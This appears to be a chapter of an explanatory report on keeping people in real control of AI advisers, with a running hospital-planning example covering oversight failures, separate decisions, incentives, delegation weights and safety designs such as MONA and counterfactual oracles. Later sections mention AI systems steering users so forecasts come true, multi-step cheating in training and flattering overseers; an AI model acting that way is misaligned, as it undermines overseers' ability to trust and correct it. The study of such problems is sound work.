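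A trained reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to detect a system's errors if all her information comes from that system. The operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments, but some of the readings were misleading. If a hospital's software wrongly records a ward as having six free beds and repeats the figure in its summary, a manager will not find the mistake by rereading the summary. She needs to be able to telephone the ward. It may also help if she records her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, as some radiologists do, so that the system cannot influence what she notices first.

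Explanations of the system's reasoning are a weaker substitute. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. The system's explanation gives the reasons for a result, but it may contain nothing that would help the reviewer discover that the result is wrong.

Human oversight works as a safeguard only if the people overseeing a system can overrule it in practice. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers could formally override software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but some local managers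 discouraged or prohibited doing so.

A human reviewer also needs more than the power to say no. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. A manager who suspects that a plan is wrong but can't ask for further checks has to either reject it on a hunch or sign it, and on a busy night she will probably sign it.

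Penalties can, in practice, remove a manager's formal power to override an AI system. Suppose a hospital manager's superiors blame her four times as much for rejecting good advice as for following bad advice. She would minimise her expected blame by overriding the system only when she is more than 80% sure that its advice is wrong. If she is 60% sure, overriding would be better for patients, assuming both mistakes harm them equally, but she would risk less blame by following the system. Requiring her to justify overrides but not approvals would also push her towards following it.

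Performance targets can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully averaged incomes, formally required staff to review debt notices. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

Oversight needs all five of these conditions, so it can meet most of them and still fail. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third. In practice they probably fail together, since an organisation that is short of staff will also be short of time and training, and less patient with people who slow things down.

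Even a reviewer who has all five may share the organisation's bad aims, as the hiring and lending experiments suggest. The EDPS therefore includes fitting intentions, though it recognises that employers shape those intentions through targets and costs. A conscientious reviewer of a scheme like Robodebt could have rejected individual notices, but only someone with authority over the whole scheme could have stopped income averaging.

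The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated, whoever signs them. This is practical advice, not a reading of the law. Under this advice, the hospital group would ask whether the software was safe enough to run without the manager's signature. If it was not, and she has four minutes for each plan, the group should not be using it that way.

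## Designing advisers and organisations that keep people in control

Some safeguards delay the software's advice until a manager has reached her own judgement. This also keeps her practising a skill she would need if the software failed.

### Deciding separately

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure for decisions with two possible answers. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

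Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the AI is right. If their errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The terms are the probabilities that the person and the AI are both right, that only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and that only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. With h at 0.7 and m at 0.8, their sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone and 0.78 for a majority vote of three people. The procedure needs 1.38 human judgements per case on average, while the three-person vote needs 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the other two disagree.

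The outcome is always the one that at least two of the three (the two people and the AI) would choose. The AI can therefore decide a case only when the two people would disagree, which happens 42% of the time in this example. Faulty or manipulated software could not produce an outcome that both people would reject.

In practice people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Suppose kappa is 0.3 between the first person and the AI, and also between the first person and the tiebreaker. Their formula for correlated decisions then gives these results:

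| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 560 | 617 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 60 | 117 |
| Person and AI disagree | 380 | 266 |
| Disagreements that the tiebreaker gets right | 266 | 155 |
| Right in the end | 826 | 772 |

When errors are correlated, the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer nearly twice as often, and nobody looks at those cases again. The tiebreaker also becomes less useful, because she tends to repeat the first person's mistakes. Overall accuracy falls to 77%, below that of the AI alone.

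Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In all six, it was more accurate than a three-person majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy would therefore let the AI decide. Using the procedure has to be justified by other benefits, such as keeping people skilled and having somebody who can answer for the decision.

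Most organisations use AI as an adviser, so a comparison with advice is more relevant to them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Separate decisions were more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The gain came from accepting correct advice more often. When correct advice contradicted people's own answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of these cases. But when wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. These people were much more stubborn than the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, perhaps because some had committed to an answer before they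 saw the advice.

Separate decisions were therefore about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the procedure would do better overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. But in a week when the hospital group's forecasts failed badly, ordinary advice might protect patients better.

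Both papers recombined judgements that people had already made. A tiebreaker in a real hospital would probably know that the case was disputed, and might examine it more carefully. The datasets also involved simple choices. The procedure could suit a decision about whether a patient is ready to go home, but it would be hard to apply to an annual budget, because two planners would hardly ever produce the same one.

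The main cost is labour. If each judgement takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases in the example with independent errors take 230 hours and yield 26 more right answers than the AI alone, or almost nine hours of work per extra right answer. With correlated errors, the group would spend 211 hours and get 28 fewer right than the AI alone, so a competitor that let the AI decide would be faster, cheaper and more accurate. Organisations can get more from the labour by saving their best people for disputes. In *Beyond AI advice*, the weakest third of decision-makers did 17 points better with one of the strongest third as tiebreaker than with AI advice.

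### Prompts that make people think first

A cheaper option is to keep one reviewer and change what she sees. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance of advice, for instance by making a user commit to an answer before the advice appears. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But they mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments such people were already better at resisting faulty advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research also found that users often considered the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

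These interventions do not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task from scratch. This fits the effort-cost model described earlier. A prompt that makes a manager pause does not make the advice easier to check.

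Giving people more information alongside an AI's advice may change how often they follow it without helping them judge whether it is right. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. Richer interfaces changed how often they accepted correct advice, but did not detectably help them tell it from incorrect advice.

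### Paying people to check

If people skip checks because the effort is not worth it to them, an organisation could reward the effort. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or identified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had identified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence.

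| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image reduced reliance on the AI the most but slightly lowered accuracy. In that group, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. A hospital that paid managers for every override or every completed check could expect similar results.

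The targeted bonus worked better, though it also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 15.4 correct images in five minutes for this group, compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus. An organisation with a fixed list of important decisions would prefer the targeted bonus for its higher accuracy, but one with a queue of patients might prefer the higher output without a bonus. The bonus also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, so it would not prompt anyone to check a confident mistake.

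*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately when researchers paid them for accuracy, but their willingness to admit ignorance did not fully recover.

### Withholding advice

A system could also stay silent when it has little to add. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who is always right on familiar tasks, is right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and pays less attention after redundant advice. In one run, the user made 91% of decisions correctly when the adviser chose when to speak, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In a broader set of simulations, selective advice beat constant advice by about three percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the user made more mistakes on familiar tasks. The simulation assumes that the advice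 is never wrong, so it shows how users might come to ignore good advice, but not how they might accept bad advice.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI system sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. Some received advice every time, while the others received none on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers measured how often they switched to the recommended option.

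Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, the AI's earlier silence raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Silence apparently raised acceptance among confident people by sparing them some of the work of reconciling the AI's view with their own.

This could help an organisation whose experts ignore a good system. It doesn't show that their judgement improved, because all the advice was sound and participants never had to reject a bad recommendation. The researchers had also told participants that the system would give advice when it was likely to help. That may have made the advice seem more authoritative, which would be a drawback if it were wrong. Silence also carries a risk in a hospital, where staff may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The system should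 at least distinguish "no problem found" from "no advice available".

### Authority that depends on a record

All these measures leave the adviser with the same standing however well it performs. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting its influence as evidence accumulates. The organisation acts on a mixture:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

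The organisation independently validates the method that produces the reference. The weight α (unrelated to the congruence α in Aghion and Tirole's model) lies between 0 and 1. It depends mainly on the AI's performance against outside evidence and on the risk involved, and much less on the AI's reported confidence. If the AI recommends 30 extra nursing shifts, the group's established method recommends 20, and α is 0.4, the group schedules 24.

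Dixon tested the scheme on synthetic data and by replaying past financial markets. The scheme scored best in most conditions, but the comparison favoured it because the score was the objective it optimises. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did better.

The formula suits quantities such as shifts or investments, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether a hospital should open a ward door. Somebody also has to maintain the reference method. If the group's planners have left, the reference may be an old spreadsheet that nobody trusts, and α will drift towards 1 because there is no trusted alternative. A good record also reveals little about rare failures, so a system could gain a great deal of authority before its first disastrous year.

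*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that limits should also depend on the task, and be stricter where a mistake is hard to reverse. An AI might draft an email freely but need more authority to send it. By this standard, the hospital group could let software adjust next Tuesday's rota, which people can change on Monday, but not let it close a ward and end its staff's contracts. The paper also proposes that AI systems stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous in context. The framework is a proposal from Google DeepMind, and the paper does not report a trial in an organisation.

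### What an organisation can change

Organisations can add further safeguards around the system. The evidence for them is thinner.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent advisers | One adviser's errors or choice of options | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who approve without checking | Used in airport security; proposed for clinicians |
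| Regular work without the system | Loss of skill or attention | Proposed; one discouraging study |
| Ability to change supplier | Dependence on a vendor | Proposed; effect on control untested |
| Separate recommending and executing | Mistakes that take effect before anyone checks | Proposed; simulated in finance |

#### Several advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how 260 people used advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, to predict incomes, criminal reoffending and the results of speed dates. People who had advice from three models predicted better than those with one on incomes (73.7% correct instead of 70.6%) and on dates, but not on reoffending, and five models brought no further improvement.

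When the three models disagreed on the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time. When all three were wrong, these people kept it only 21% of the time, and the other tasks showed the same pattern. People therefore find an error much harder to resist when all the models share it, and shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

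*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can agree without depending on one another, because they may all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This matters to researchers who want to explain the agreement, but it does little to help a manager, who most needs a second adviser on the hard questions, where the models may all fail.

Using one AI to check another is less reliable when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers correct when they would have made the same mistake. A different kind of source, such as a phone call to staff on a hospital ward, may be a more useful check than another AI.

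#### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some itself. Suppose the hospital group adds 20 bad plans to a year's work and a manager catches 12 of them, or 60%. If she also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in all, and she missed about 20. The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because nobody knows what the missed errors look like.

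The same method can train people. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, along with an independent first assessment of the patient, but does not test this training. Managers who know about planted errors may also start to reject good plans.

#### Working without the system

Regular work without the system may not be enough to keep skills. In the Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced, even though they still did almost half of their procedures without it. The patients may have changed, so this does not show that practice is useless. It does suggest that the group should measure unaided performance instead of assuming that a monthly session protects it. Staff could practise by planning by hand in parallel with the software, so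 that patients would not receive worse plans, though the group would still pay for the staff's hours.

#### Changing supplier

In the earlier example, the cost of leaving the vendor rose by £1.5 million over five years because the group did not replace the 15 planners who left. Replacing them at £50,000 a year each would have avoided that rise but cost £2.25 million in salaries, so a finance director would probably refuse.

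A cheaper compromise might be for the group to keep a few planners who can train others, store its data in a form that rival systems can read, and use a rival system at one site. European Union law already requires banks and other financial firms to have plans for leaving suppliers of critical technology. The group would have to rehearse its exit plan, because a written plan does not show that a firm could leave.

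#### Separating recommending from executing

The group could prevent the planning software from moving patients, signing contracts or changing its own records. A person or a separate, simpler program would carry out approved plans and reject any that broke fixed rules, such as minimum staffing. This limits the damage from a faulty recommendation, but it protects managers' formal authority better than their real authority, since they can still approve everything the software recommends. It also adds delay, and on a busy night waiting 20 minutes may harm a patient more than an imperfect bed plan would. This separation is therefore more suitable for quarterly budgets than for allocating beds.

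### Advisers with less reason to steer people

An organisation can monitor whether an adviser is influencing its users, or a developer can try to remove the incentive for that influence. One way to remove it is to score each forecast separately, so that a system gains nothing by making a manager easier to predict later. But a vendor can restore that incentive by keeping whichever version performs best over a year.

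Such short-horizon objectives are also poorly suited to a two-year plan. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a compromise called MONA, in which training rewards only the immediate step but the reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether that step will prove useful later. In their experiments, MONA prevented some multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced. However, the system learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance, and it may also learn to flatter an overseer who is easily flattered.

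#### Counterfactual oracles

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a counterfactual oracle that earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. The hospital group might hide one forecast in 20 at random, record what happens, and score the system on the hidden forecasts alone. A forecast that nobody reads cannot change the outcome, so the system could not raise its score by giving the "long stay" forecast that makes itself come true.

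Under this design, the group doesn't see 5% of its forecasts, and developers can score only those, or 50 in every 1,000. The forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody saw them, which is useful for warning of a surge but less useful to a manager who wants to know what will happen once she acts. Earlier visible forecasts could still shape staff habits in ways that make later hidden forecasts easier to get right, so developers would also have to score each hidden forecast separately. However, the group could use the hidden cases to see how well staff manage without the system.

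#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and colleagues proposed a broader design in 2025 called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals about what happens in the world. An organisation could ask it how likely each plan is to leave a hospital ward short of nurses, or use it to block another AI's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. The proposal was a research plan and included no results from a complete system.

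Even with a perfect predictor, somebody still has to choose a plan. If the hospital group's staff wrote a short program that used the predictor to estimate waiting times under 10,000 plans and recommended the plan with the shortest wait, they would have rebuilt an optimiser on top of a system without goals. The earlier debate about tools and agents suggests they would have good commercial reasons to do so. The design would still help, because the group could read and change the objective in the program, but it would not ensure that the group chose the objective wisely.

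#### Rewarding human options

Developers could instead reward an adviser for preserving what people can do. Researchers use "empowerment" for the amount of influence a person's actions have over what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain result, it is

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the person can bring about)

A manager who can still reach eight bed arrangements has 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can reach two has 1 bit. If the system's objective included empowerment, it would penalise plans that used every spare bed on Monday or dismissed the only people who could plan by hand. Including empowerment does not require the system to know what the manager wants.

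The formula counts outcomes whether or not anybody values them, so eight bad arrangements score higher than two good ones. It also matters whose options the formula counts. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI that increased one person's empowerment reduced another's. A hospital system might keep the manager's options open by leaving nurses on call every weekend. Someone also has to decide how much extra waiting time to accept for one more bit of empowerment, which is the same kind of choice as setting the weight on cost.

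### Developers' rules on autonomy and power

Companies that make general-purpose models also publish rules for how the models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to avoid encouraging reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reason it gives is that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation, as the earlier example of 20 staff illustrated. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, tells its models to leave users free to reach their own conclusions and not to steer them towards the models' own agenda. It also commits OpenAI not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy.

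These rules could stop a chief executive from getting an AI to falsify waiting times. They work less well against gradual loss of control, because no one makes a request that a model could refuse. A manager who stops reading budget plans might sincerely endorse her reliance on the AI, but the patients whose care depends on those plans have had no say. The companies also write the rules, train their models on them and can change them, so a hospital that relies on the rules for protection is still relying on its vendor.

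Published rules at least give outsiders something to test. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude come from December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so repeating their analysis could show whether potentially disempowering conversations have become rarer since. But a developer might hesitate to enforce such rules strictly. Users tended to like those conversations, and a company that trained its model to hand decisions back to users could lose some users to a rival that did not.
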